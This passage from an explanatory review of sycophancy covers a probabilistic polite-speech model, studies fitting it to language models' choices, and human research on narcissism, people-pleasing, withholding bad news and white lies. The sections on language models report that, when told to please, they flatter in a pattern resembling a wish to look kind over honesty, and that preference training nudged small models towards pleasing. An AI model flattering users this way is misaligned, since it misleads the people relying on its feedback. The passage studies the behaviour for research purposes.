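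| Goal left out | Log Bayes factor against the full model | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None (the full model) | – | 97% |
| Making Bob feel good | −11.14 | 96% |
| Looking a certain way | −25.06 | 92% |
| Both of these | −274.89 | 83% |
| Being informative | −864 | 23% |

Dropping the presentational goal from the model makes the data about 76 billion times less probable (a log Bayes factor of −25.06), while dropping the social goal makes them about 69,000 times less probable. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when Ann had both goals and the poem deserved nothing.

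So people seem to expect speakers to care about how they come across, as well as how the listener feels. But a model in which Ann has no wish to be kind, and only wants to look a certain way, still explains 96% of the variance. For the scenarios in which Ann wants to make Bob feel good, its fitted $\phi$ drops to 0.04, so a wish to look kind replaces the missing wish to be kind. This makes the two wishes hard to tell apart in data about what people say, even though they are separate in the algebra.

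The weights for the full model were as follows.

| Ann's stated goal | Informational | Social | Presentational | φ she wants Bob to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weights within a row are hard to compare because they multiply different quantities. Social utility is measured in hearts, and presentational utility is the logarithm of a probability, so 0.44 of one is not obviously more than 0.31 of the other. The presentational weight is the largest in every row, but that doesn't show that people care most about looking good. Comparisons down a column are safer. Ann's social weight is highest, and her presentational weight lowest, when her aim is to be kind.

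The model's prediction of hedging is also more delicate than its $r^2$ of 0.97 suggests, which leaves some doubt about how well it explains hedging. The re-implementation used the raw proportions of people who thought each word applied, instead of estimating the words' meanings jointly with the model's other parameters. With those numbers, the model did not predict whether an Ann with both goals would prefer "terrible" or "not terrible" for a hopeless poem. The re-implementation also rounded the target $\phi$ from 0.36 to 0.25, which may have contributed. This result doesn't affect the finding that people hedge.

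People may also hedge for reasons that aren't in the model. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, study speakers who don't know what their listener thinks. Someone delighted by an election result may call it "interesting" to avoid a clash of opinions, since she can retreat if the other person turns out to be appalled. Yoon and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because Bob has no opinion of his poem to clash with, but chatbot users often do have opinions of their own.

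Some politeness also involves no calculation. Terkourafi (2023), in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research*, argues that speakers vary in how much they think about what the hearer will make of them, and may not think about it at all in the moment when they use routine polite forms. For example, Japanese speakers often use honorifics automatically. This is a human parallel to the reading of sycophancy as habit. In the model, a person who says "not bad" out of habit would look like someone managing her reputation.

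### Putting language models in Ann's place

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, fitted the polite-speech model to language models' answers. They used the same scenarios and eight phrases as the human experiment, but with ratings from one to five stars instead of zero to three hearts. They dropped the penalty for longer phrases, since a language model can pick "not amazing" from a list as easily as "amazing".

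They tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o ran without *reasoning*, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini ran with it, each at a low and a medium setting. All six date from between late 2024 and spring 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

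The researchers framed each scenario in three ways, asking the language model what a third person would tell the listener, what the user should say, or what it would say itself. In some runs they gave the model no goal. In others they told it to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both.

Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, report that models given no goal often put being informative ahead of being kind. Reasoning strengthened this tendency. It raised $\phi$ by about 0.23 at the low setting and 0.21 at the medium one, so reasoning models answered more like speakers who want to be seen as informative.

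Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found much the same with a different method in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. They gave eleven language models the scenarios with and without goals, and checked which goal produced answers most like those given without a goal. For GPT-4o, the informative goal matched best, with a correlation of 0.99. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and most of the others, the combined goal of being informative and kind matched best. The goal of only making the listener feel good matched worst for ten of the eleven models.

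Murthy and colleagues hypothesised that sycophancy would appear in the polite-speech model as a high presentational weight, a low $\phi$, and low informational and social weights. This describes a speaker who badly wants to look kind but cares little about either the truth or the listener's feelings. All three families of language models converged on this pattern when the researchers told them to put making someone feel good ahead of giving useful feedback.

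When Ann's goal was to be kind, human participants' choices gave more weight to Bob's feelings and less to her image. In the language models, the same goal mainly raised the presentational weight, and their $\phi$ fell sharply. Murthy and colleagues report that goals affected the models much more than they affected people, and that only the pattern of informational weights closely resembled the human one.

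Some of that exaggeration may come from pooling the human data. Zhao and Hawkins found that language models nearly always picked the same phrase for a given scenario, while people's choices were spread over several. The human figures combine answers from 202 people who may have disagreed with each other, which would make people's response to each goal look milder.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through preference training. Training on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher social weight than training on a synthetic instruction-following dataset, so human raters' choices seem to have pushed the models towards pleasing. But the starting model mattered more than the dataset, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

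These results should be read with caution because the task may have been too hard for models of this size. Zhao and Hawkins found that the smaller models they tried often couldn't do the multiple-choice task at all. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's answers.

### Does the pattern show a wish to be admired?

If we take the prompted pattern at face value, language-model sycophancy looks more like concern for one's image than like pleasing. That would be surprising, because AI researchers usually describe sycophancy as pleasing the user.

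However, the presentational term covers only an image that ranges from honest to kind, so a speaker can score highly on it without wanting to look clever, important or better than the listener. The closest human counterpart to a high presentational weight with a low $\phi$ would be communal narcissism, the wish to be admired for exceptional kindness. Even that is an imperfect match, because many people want to seem nice without wanting to be admired for it or seen as exceptional.

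A speaker who wanted to be admired as a brilliant critic might well prefer "terrible", and in the model this would count as a wish to look honest. The thesis *Polite language reflects competing informational and social goals* defines the presentational goal more broadly, as presenting oneself as "a particular kind of individual". Under that definition, one could add a term for how likely Bob is to conclude that Ann has superb taste. A high weight on that term would be much better evidence of admiration-seeking in the ordinary sense.

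The low social weight is also odd because the prompt asked the language models to make someone feel good, which is almost word for word the definition of social utility. One possibility is that language models told to please behave like people who only want to look kind. Another is that the fit attributed their choices to the wrong term. In the illustration above, a wish to look kind and a wish to make Bob feel good rank the three phrases in the same order, from "amazing" to "not amazing" to "terrible". The fit can therefore distinguish the two wishes only by finer differences in how often a language model picks each phrase. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the second-order model may be complex enough to make its weights hard to estimate reliably.

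The four parts of the signature also aren't independent successes, because the weights add up to one, so a high presentational weight leaves less for the other two.

Even if the weights are right, they describe what language models do when told to please, so they don't show that the models flatter people without being told to. The fits do show that a short instruction can easily produce the pattern, which matters if users or companies give such instructions. The default result is the relevant one for uninstructed behaviour, and it leaned towards information.

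The default result, though, doesn't show that these models weren't sycophantic in ordinary use. The scenarios told them how many stars the poem or cake deserved, so they never had to judge its quality themselves, and flattery can come from an inflated judgement. The person whose feelings were at stake was also a character in a story. In the version where the user asks "What should I say?", the user is the one giving feedback, so a model that wanted to please the user would have no particular reason to spare the baker's feelings.

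The list of eight phrases is a further limit. Zhao and Hawkins also had 156 people and three language models answer the scenarios in their own words. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 described the performance with an adjective, as the fixed phrases do, and only 35 of those used negation to be polite. In the polite-speech model, "It wasn't terrible" reveals the presentational goal, but hardly anyone writes it when they can choose their own words. A chatbot can spare someone's feelings in many other ways, such as praising one good line and not mentioning the rest, and open-ended tests of sycophancy can detect these.

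Similar answers can also come from different processes inside a language model. In *Gotta Catch them all*, a classifier that saw only the text identified which of three hypothesised kinds of sycophancy had produced it 57.8% of the time, although the models' internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly.

The polite-speech model does suggest a better experiment, a version of the anonymous comment on the friend's poem. If Bob will never learn that Ann wrote the comment, the presentational term should drop out and the social term should stay the same. If a language model still praised the poem under that condition, the wish to look kind would be a poor description of its praise, though a model that praised out of habit would also still praise it.

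## Trait and clinical studies of narcissism and people-pleasing

It is hard to tell from Ann's choice of words whether she wants to be kind or to look kind. The two wishes should be easier to tell apart in people who have one of them to excess. Psychiatrists count an extreme need for admiration as part of narcissistic personality disorder. They have no specific diagnosis for people-pleasing; the nearest is dependent personality disorder.

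*Narcissistic and dependent traits and behavior in four archetypal 2-person, 2-choice games* (Reed, Cooke and colleagues, 2024) summarises how DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines both kinds of trait.

| | Narcissistic personality disorder | Dependent personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Core pattern | Grandiosity, need for admiration, lack of empathy | Excessive need for care, submissive and clinging behaviour, fear of separation |
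| View of oneself | Important, special, entitled | Inadequate, helpless when alone |
| Wants from others | Excessive admiration | Reassurance, support, someone to take responsibility |
| Treatment of others | Exploits and envies them, acts arrogantly | Finds it hard to disagree, goes to excessive lengths for support |

*Psychiatric comorbidities and sexual health risks in HIV-serodiscordant heterosexual couples* lists eight features of dependent personality disorder, at least five of which are required for a diagnosis. Only two of them, avoiding disagreement out of fear and going to excessive lengths to get support, sound like people-pleasing, so a patient could be diagnosed without having either.

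Dependent patients who do please others seem to have a further purpose. Reed and colleagues suggest that someone who fears losing a carer's support may give up her own needs to keep other people happy. She might praise a friend's bad poem, for example, so that the friend will stay. She is more like Aristotle's flatterer, who pleases people for money, than his obsequious man, who pleases them with no further aim, although she wants protection rather than money.

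Most people who crave admiration or hate to disappoint anyone have no disorder, so psychologists also measure both tendencies as traits that everyone has to some degree. Reed and colleagues gave short questionnaires on narcissism and dependency to 1,137 people, most of them in Britain. Each also played one of four games for a few cents, supposedly against another participant.

In one of the games, two people have quarrelled, and each must either go to the other's house to apologise or wait at home for an apology. If both wait, they get 10 cents each. If both go, they find empty houses and get nothing. If only one goes, that person gets 20 cents and the one who waits gets 30. Players who went to apologise scored higher on dependency than those who waited (11.1 versus 9.3 out of 24). In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can cheat a trusting partner, players who cheated scored higher on narcissism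 than those who didn't (11.3 versus 7.8 out of 40).

These results come from games in which the partner sent no message. When the partner first made a promise or a threat, most of the differences disappeared. Overall, narcissism predicted selfish choices in four of twelve comparisons, and dependency predicted cooperative choices in two.

The result for apologising is statistically weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Apologising also meant giving up little money. Since 77% of players waited, a player facing a typical partner would have earned about 15.5 cents by going and 14.5 cents by staying at home.

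### Admiration and rivalry

Psychologists distinguish *grandiose* narcissism, which is bold and openly superior, from *vulnerable* narcissism, which is withdrawn and easily hurt. *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry* (Back, Küfner and colleagues, 2013) gives the best-known account of how grandiose narcissists seek admiration. It proposes that they have one overarching goal, to maintain a grandiose view of themselves, and two strategies for reaching it.

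Suppose a grandiose narcissist is reading his poems at a local poetry evening. In the strategy called *admiration*, he tries to get others to admire him. He wants to be unique and thinks about his own greatness, which makes him confident, expressive and charming. The audience's attention and praise boost his ego and encourage him to keep promoting himself.

Then a younger poet gets more applause, and he turns to *rivalry*, a strategy for stopping others from tearing him down. He wants to be above her, tells himself that she has no talent, and becomes irritable or hostile. People like and trust him less as a result, and he takes their criticism as another threat, so he defends himself even harder. Back and colleagues expect admiration to help mostly with new acquaintances, while rivalry does most of its harm in long relationships.

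The questionnaire for the two strategies, admiration and rivalry, has eighteen statements, none of which is about making anyone feel good. People rate each statement from 1 to 6. Admiration items include "I will someday be famous" and "I manage to be the center of attention with my outstanding contributions". Rivalry items include "I want my rivals to fail" and "I react annoyed if another person steals the show from me".

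Among 953 German-speaking internet users, people who scored higher on admiration also tended to score higher on rivalry (r = 0.43). But the two relate very differently to self-esteem, empathy and the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. These correlations come from samples of 854 to 1,814 people.

| | Admiration | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.31 | −0.11 |
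| Agreeableness | −0.04 | −0.42 |
| Neuroticism | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Self-esteem | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | −0.43 |

Earlier research had found that grandiose narcissists are more extraverted and less agreeable than other people. In these data, extraversion correlates with admiration, while disagreeableness and the lack of empathy in the diagnostic criteria correlate with rivalry. A narcissist's desire for admiration is almost unrelated to how agreeable or empathic he says he is, so pleasant manners don't rule out a wish to be admired, in a person or a chatbot.

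Other people notice these differences too. Friends' and relatives' ratings agreed moderately well with participants' own scores for admiration (0.51) and less well for rivalry (0.27). In group discussions among 202 students, the others saw those high in admiration as more assertive and sociable but hardly any more likeable, and those high in rivalry as less trustworthy and less likeable.

Back and colleagues also filmed 96 students introducing themselves, reading a weather forecast and applying for an imaginary scholarship. Students high in admiration had more self-assured voices and used more expressive gestures. They were no warmer than the rest, and if anything smiled a little less. Their charm seems to have come mostly from confidence. But the students spoke to a camera for 25 seconds at a time, and people may well be warmer with someone in the room to win over.

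### Status as the goal

In Back and colleagues' account, narcissists use other people's admiration to maintain their high opinion of themselves. Grapsas, Brummelman and colleagues (2020) argue the reverse in *The "Why" and "How" of Narcissism*. They think this high opinion serves to help narcissists gain social status (prominence, respect and influence in a group), because confident people convince others of their talents more easily.

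The two accounts would differ about a narcissist who received proof of his genius that he could never show anyone. The proof should give him some satisfaction if he mainly wants to think well of himself, but it is of little use to him if he mainly wants status. Only a narcissist who mainly wants status is an admiration-seeker in the strict sense, since he needs other people to think highly of him.

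Grapsas and colleagues divide the pursuit of status into four steps. Narcissists first select situations where they can gain status, which tend to be public and hierarchical. They then watch for signs of how they and their competitors are doing, judge whether showing off will work, and act. They usually show off, because they overrate their own abilities. If they think showing off will fail, they try to bring somebody else down. Laboratory studies in which narcissists receive insults or criticism fit this part of the model.

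Narcissists are also thought to want status more than affiliation, or getting on well with people. Grapsas and colleagues cite studies in which narcissists made up more stories about power than other people did, and slightly fewer about closeness. Narcissists also daydreamed more about heroism and glory, but no more about love. An admiration-seeker of this kind would please people only when it raised his standing.

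Parts of the model are still conjecture. For instance, Grapsas and colleagues expect narcissists to pay special attention to other people's luxury goods and displays of pride, but they don't cite a direct test of this. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* points out that much of the research on how narcissists regulate themselves has used laboratory tasks that openly evaluate people. Almost anyone would worry about how they come across there, so the results may not apply well to relaxed settings, such as supper with an old friend.

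### Measuring the wish to please

The established trait closest to people-pleasing is *sociotropy*, a strong investment in other people's acceptance. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck contrasted it with autonomy, an investment in independence. The Sociotropy–Autonomy Scale measures each trait with thirty items.

*Dysfunctional Attitudes, Sociotropy–Autonomy, and Intimate Partner Violence Victimization in Emerging Adulthood* describes a French version that divides sociotropy into three parts. Twelve items cover the importance of other people's opinions, such as the fear that others would dislike you if they knew your faults. Eleven cover worry about separation, such as feeling lonely at home at night. The other seven, labelled "attention to others", come closest to people-pleasing and include "I feel I have to be nice to other people".

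That item doesn't show why a person has to be nice. She might be afraid of being left, or she might think it rude to behave otherwise. A total sociotropy score also can't separate pleasing from a dislike of being alone. Someone who hates being alone but is happy to give her frank opinion of people's poems could score as high as someone who praises every poem she hears. The seven items are therefore more useful than the total for studying pleasing.

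Another questionnaire separates pleasing others from wanting to be liked. *Associations Between Early Childcare Environment and Different Aspects of Adulthood Sociability*, which followed people in Finland for 32 years, used a set of scales for what psychologists call reward dependence. "I like to please other people as much as I can" is on the sentimentality scale, while caring whether other people like you is on the dependence scale. This resembles the difference between pleasing from sympathy and pleasing for credit, though the six dependence items correlate only weakly with one another. The questionnaire's designers also chose to separate the scales, so the separation isn't evidence that the brain makes the same division.

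### Wanting to be admired and wanting to be liked

Older clinical evidence mildly suggests that narcissistic people are not unusually sociotropic, though one might expect them to be if admiration-seeking and pleasing came from the same drive. *Personality Factors and Depressive Configurations* reviews two studies that used diagnostic criteria from before 1994. In one, sociotropy was associated with dependent and histrionic personality disorders, and narcissistic personality disorder was not among those listed. In the other, dependency was associated with dependent, histrionic and borderline traits, while narcissistic traits were associated with self-criticism. Neither study's result separates grandiose from vulnerable narcissism, a distinction that matters a good deal.

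In *Desperately Seeking Status*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2021) asked people separately how much they want *status* (being respected and admired) and how much they want *inclusion* (being liked and accepted). A typical status item is "I aspire, first and foremost, to be a person of importance and distinction", while a typical inclusion item is about wanting many friends and close relationships.

This study is about wanting to be liked, which comes closer to pleasing for credit, where you want someone to feel good about you. It is not about pleasing from sympathy, where you want the other person to feel good.

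The table gives the results of two online studies, with 309 and 367 participants. The first two columns of numbers are simple correlations between narcissism and each desire. The last two are regression coefficients, which show how strongly narcissism is associated with each desire after controlling for the other desire and for how much status and inclusion participants think they already have.

| | Status | Inclusion | Status, others held equal | Inclusion, others held equal |
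|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandiose, study 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.66 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerable, study 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Grandiose, study 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Vulnerable, study 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Vulnerable narcissists want to be admired and liked about equally, but they feel that they are neither, or at least no more so than anyone else. Grandiose narcissists clearly want to be admired, but in the first study they were much less interested in being liked. Mahadevan and Jordan suggest that grandiose narcissists may want inclusion mainly because it helps them gain status.

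In the second study, grandiose narcissism had a correlation of 0.69 with a desire for inclusion, and a small association remained after the statistical adjustments. The evidence is therefore less consistent than Mahadevan and Jordan's summary that the two are not associated.

The difference between the studies may come from the format of the questionnaires. In the first study, people answered the grandiose narcissism scale by choosing between pairs of statements. In the second, people rated how far they agreed with each statement, as they did on the scales for status and inclusion. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which would raise every correlation in the second study but not the ones for grandiose narcissism in the first. A similar problem arises when researchers give personality questionnaires to language models.

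Byrnes tentatively suggests that narcissists respond unusually strongly to all attention, which implies that they should dread disappointing people as well as crave praise. These results fit that description fairly well for vulnerable narcissists, but poorly for the grandiose narcissists in the first study.

### Communal narcissism

Some narcissists want admiration for their kindness. In 2012, Jochen Gebauer and colleagues introduced the idea of *communal narcissism*, in which people see themselves as exceptionally warm and moral. *Translating trait to state assessment* treats it as one of two related forms of grandiose narcissism. The other is *agentic* narcissism, in which people see themselves as exceptional for their ambition and drive. A communal narcissist would tell the poet that her poem is wonderful, and he would be pleased to hear later that she calls him the most supportive person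 she knows.

People high in communal narcissism may well help others more, at least when others can see it. In *Communal narcissism and internet altruistic behavior of Chinese college student*, students higher in communal narcissism also did more to help people online. Their efforts to manage the impression they made online statistically accounted for part of this link. The link was weaker in students with higher self-esteem, as we would expect if some of the helping served to make students feel less insecure about themselves. But the study is correlational, and helping people online could also lead students to care more about their image there.

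A sharper test compares public helping with anonymous helping, which resembles the anonymous comment on the poem. In *I'm More Prosocial than Others*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for narcissism in general. In a survey of 932 people, more narcissistic people reported a stronger tendency to help in public, but not to help anonymously. In two smaller experiments, the researchers used stories to put some participants into a more narcissistic frame of mind, then gave everyone a chance to donate real money. Narcissism again went with greater generosity in public.

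The survey fits admiration-seeking better than pleasing from sympathy, because a person who only wanted others to feel good would have no reason to prefer an audience. It doesn't rule out that narcissists help anonymously as much as anyone else. The experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of such brief primes.

A communal narcissist wants credit for being kind, but might also enjoy making people happy for its own sake. Byrnes would expect the two to go together.

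### Vulnerable narcissism

Vulnerable narcissists may be the easiest narcissists to mistake for people-pleasers. Mahadevan and Jordan cite research that links vulnerable narcissism to low self-esteem, submissive behaviour and anxious attachment, which are also common in dependent people. One questionnaire for vulnerable narcissism includes the statement "I need others to acknowledge me". Someone who feels this way may agree with others because she can't bear to lose their good opinion.

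Other items show a different attitude to people. In one, the respondent admits to being secretly annoyed when others bring her their troubles and want her sympathy. In another, she says she sometimes avoids people for fear that they will disappoint her, whereas dependent patients tend to cling to others.

Vulnerable narcissists are also more hostile than they may seem. *Translating trait to state assessment* describes entitlement and antagonism as a core that both forms of narcissism share. In Back and colleagues' data, pathological vulnerability correlated 0.57 with rivalry and only 0.25 with admiration, and the link with admiration almost vanished once they took rivalry into account. People with dependent personality disorder, by contrast, describe themselves as agreeable and eager to go along with what others want.

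A vulnerable narcissist and a dependent person might praise the same bad poem in the same anxious voice. If the poet were delighted but forgot to thank them, the vulnerable narcissist would probably resent it. The dependent person would mind less, as long as the poet still seemed likely to stay, and a person who pleases from sympathy wouldn't mind at all.

### Causes and treatment

Clinicians have a reasonably detailed theory of why dependent people please others, but little strong evidence about what makes them dependent. *The Relationship Between Early Maladaptive Schemas and Cluster C Personality Disorder Traits*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes two kinds of dependency. People with *functional* dependency lack the confidence to make decisions or start tasks without help. People with *emotional* dependency believe they cannot function without a close, nurturing relationship and are terrified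 of losing it, so they give in to others' wishes and suppress their own needs. Both kinds fall under the same diagnosis, but only emotional dependency produces much people-pleasing.

*Risk and Protective Factors for Personality Disorders* grades the evidence from published meta-analyses. Of eight possible risk factors for dependent personality disorder, seven had a statistically significant association with it, but the evidence for all seven received the lowest grade. The grades for childhood maltreatment and abuse improved when the reviewers dropped a requirement for at least 1,000 cases, so small samples partly explain the low grades. Childhood abuse and neglect have better-supported links with borderline personality disorder, which suggests that they raise the risk of several disorders and can't by themselves explain why someone becomes a pleaser.

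The models of Back and of Grapsas and colleagues explain how narcissism persists better than they explain how it starts. Praise encourages more self-promotion, and conflict encourages more hostility. Grapsas and colleagues think these sequences become habits through repetition. That could be true whatever first made a person want so much status.

Therapists treat both disorders mainly with talk therapy, and neither has a well-established treatment of its own. Reed and colleagues note that researchers have studied both less than other personality disorders. There isn't enough evidence to say that a therapy that helps with one doesn't help with the other.

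The theories imply different treatment targets. If a dependent patient agrees with everyone because she fears abandonment, she needs to find out that people will stay when she disagrees with them. Reassuring a grandiose narcissist that people will stay would not address his motive, since he may not much care whether they do. Grapsas and colleagues suggest that intervening early in the pursuit of status may be more effective than intervening late. They infer this from their model and have no trial to support it. In practice, early intervention might mean changing which situations a narcissist seeks out, or what he notices in them, before trying to stop him from boasting.

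### What correlations can show about drives

The desires for status and inclusion are highly correlated, at 0.66 in one study and 0.73 in the other, but they could still be separate drives. Hunger and thirst are separate, for example, and people who do hard physical work probably have more of both. The desires for status and inclusion could likewise share a cause, such as insecurity, or people could pursue one as a means to the other.

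Narcissistic and dependent people differ in agreeableness, in how they see themselves and in what they want from others, but these differences also don't establish that different drives are at work. Admiration and rivalry have opposite correlations with self-esteem, even though both serve the same goal in Back and colleagues' model. A single drive might look like narcissism in a confident person and dependency in a frightened one.

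The correlations count against the simplest one-drive theory, in which people differ only in how much approval they want. If this theory were right, grandiose and vulnerable narcissists would want admiration and liking in roughly the same proportions, but in Mahadevan and Jordan's first study they clearly did not. The two groups must also differ in some other way, which could be a second drive or a trait such as confidence that directs a single drive towards different people and rewards.

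Statistical adjustment can't settle whether narcissistic people want to be liked for its own sake or for the admiration it brings. When Mahadevan and Jordan controlled for the desire for status, the link between grandiose narcissism and the desire for inclusion changed from 0.22 to −0.28. The adjusted figure compares people who have the same desire for admiration but differ in how much they want to be liked. If people often want to be liked because it brings admiration, this comparison removes much of the motive it is supposed to measure.

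All of these figures also compare different people, so they can't show what happens within one person who wants her boss to admire her, wants her mother to be happy, and praises poems by both. To find that out, an experimenter has to remove one of the rewards and see whether the praise stops.

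## Experiments on why people flatter, spare feelings and take offence

Telling a poet that her poem is bad means breaking minor bad news, and people tend to put off or avoid breaking bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the *MUM effect* in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour or an obvious punishment for delivering the message.

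In another early experiment, a participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. While both actors were out of the room, an experimenter came in and gave the participant a phone message for that actor. When the actor expecting the news returned first, every participant passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. When the other actor returned first, 85% of participants said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad.

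Participants were willing to talk about bad news, but many held it back from the person it would hurt. That person was also the most likely to think badly of the messenger, so the result is consistent with either a wish to spare her feelings or a wish to keep her good opinion.

### Sparing the hearer or looking sorry

In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, Bond and Anderson (1987) tried to find out whether people hesitate to give bad news because they dislike hurting others or because they want to be seen as reluctant. Participants told a test-taker whether he had passed or failed. They hesitated over bad news when he could see them, but not when he couldn't. Someone who simply hated hurting people should have hesitated in both conditions. Bond and Anderson concluded that the hesitation was a public display, which shows the recipient that the messenger is sorry to have to tell him.

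Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, came to a different conclusion. He asked 360 students at an American college to imagine that they had accidentally glimpsed a close friend's exam score. The friend needed 75% to graduate on time, and had either reached it or fallen short. The friend then asked in person, by text or by email whether the student knew the result. Nobody else knew the student had seen it, so the student could have kept quiet without being caught.

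Dibble analysed the 309 students who correctly remembered how the friend had contacted them. Their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 out of 7 when the news was bad and 2.27 when it was good. The kind of news accounted for about half the variation in reluctance (η² = 0.53), which is a very large effect. The way the friend made contact had no detectable effect.

Dibble also asked what worried them. The table gives the standardised regression coefficient for each worry, controlling for the other two.

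| Worry | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Upsetting the friend | 0.79 |
| Getting the blame | 0.12 |
| Seeming insensitive or otherwise looking bad | −0.12 (not significant) |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that people keep quiet to spare their friends. A friend who receives an email still knows who sent it, so changing the channel didn't remove the messenger's reason to worry about his image. The regression also combined students who had good news with students who had bad news. Only those with bad news had much reason to fear upsetting anyone, so part of the 0.79 may just reflect that bad news is harder to share. Finally, the situation was imaginary, and saying "I'd hate to hurt my friend" makes a person look better than saying "I'd hate to look insensitive".

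Dibble suggests that the two experiments may be compatible because he measured how reluctant people felt, while Bond and Anderson measured what people did. Perhaps the reluctance comes mainly from the news itself, and an audience affects how much of that reluctance people show.

People might also pause before giving bad news because it takes longer to find the words. Dibble, Wisner and colleagues (2015), in *Hesitation to Share Bad News*, tested this in two experiments, in which 135 and 138 participants gave a stranger good, neutral or bad news. Some had a script, so they didn't have to think what to say. Both experiments supported the view that the delay is a form of politeness.

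People also seem to hold back bad news when there is nobody to impress. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), O'Neal, Levine and Frank left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important. They didn't know the recipient, and returning a card would have done little for their reputation. Some may have thought that serious bad news shouldn't arrive on a dirty postcard, but that would also be concern for the recipient.

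### Lies that help someone else

Economists have studied situations in which people can lie to benefit a stranger. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) distinguish *altruistic white lies*, which help the other person at the liar's expense, from *Pareto white lies*, which help both. Altruistic white lies help separate motives because the liar loses money by telling them.

In the Pareto version of Erat and Gneezy's experiment, a sender learned that a die had landed on 2 and then told a receiver a number. If the receiver chose 2, each of them got $20, and if she chose any other number, each got $30. Only the sender knew that a wrong choice paid better. Even so, 35% of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy inferred that many people dislike lying in itself. If they are right, this dislike restrains flattery whether the flatterer wants to please or to be admired.

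Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and asked them what they expected to happen. Thirty-two told the truth, but 24 of these expected the receiver not to believe them. Most of the 24 said they were trying to get the highest payoff, so they told the truth to mislead. Vanberg estimated that only 6% to 16% of his participants were averse to lying as such. In two new experiments, he made it easier for senders to trust that receivers would follow the message, and found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying.

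The question isn't settled. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2021) lists thirteen studies of lies that help both sides, and ten of them report some reluctance to lie. Vanberg's result mainly shows that experimenters can easily mistake strategic behaviour for moral reluctance when the outcome depends on what someone else will do.

In *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015), Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the second player no decision to make. They assigned the first player, recruited through Mechanical Turk, to group 1 or group 2, and the player had to report which one. The report alone determined what both players earned.

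| Type of lie | If she tells the truth | If she lies | Participants | Lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 10 cents each | 15 cents each | 598 | 83% |
| Altruistic | 10 cents each | 9 cents for her, 30 for the other player | 614 | 23% |

So nearly a quarter of people told a lie that lost them a cent and gave a stranger another twenty cents. They could expect little thanks or admiration from the other player. Other experiments found similar rates, with 24% of men and 17% of women lying across twenty versions of the altruistic lie with 2,940 participants.

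The other three-quarters weren't necessarily mean to refuse a kindness that cost a cent. Some may have objected to lying, and some to ending up with less than a third of what the other player got. The experiment can't distinguish these objections from indifference to the stranger.

Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues then gave everyone one of two tasks. Some could share twenty cents with a stranger, and others played a Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could give up ten cents so that a stranger received twenty. People who had told the altruistic lie shared slightly more, though the difference was only clearly significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. They also had about three and a half times the odds of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This supports the idea that they lied out of generosity.

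The pattern reversed for lies that helped both players. Truth-tellers were more generous than liars and had about twice the odds of cooperating. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues suggest that some people follow rules about doing the right thing, such as telling the truth and sharing, whatever the consequences. A lie that helps someone else is therefore poor evidence of kindness when the liar profits too. The same applies to a chatbot company whose users come back because the chatbot flatters them.

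Because these experiments are about money, they test generosity better than the desire to please. The second player gets thirty cents, and his reaction plays no part in the experiment. Someone who told the altruistic lie might have enjoyed imagining him pleased, or might just have thought that thirty cents was better than ten.

### When a kind lie earns credit

Outside an anonymous game, someone who tells a kind lie may benefit from it. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues summarise two papers by Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer on lies that help others at little or no cost to the liar. In the 2014 paper, people judged those who told such lies to be more moral than those who told the truth. In the 2015 paper, people entrusted more money to someone who had told such a lie in an earlier game.

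Someone who seeks admiration would therefore have a good reason to tell kind lies where others can appreciate them, and so would someone who wanted only to please. Levine and Schweitzer's work explains why the two motives are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, where the person who benefits from the lie often also judges the liar.

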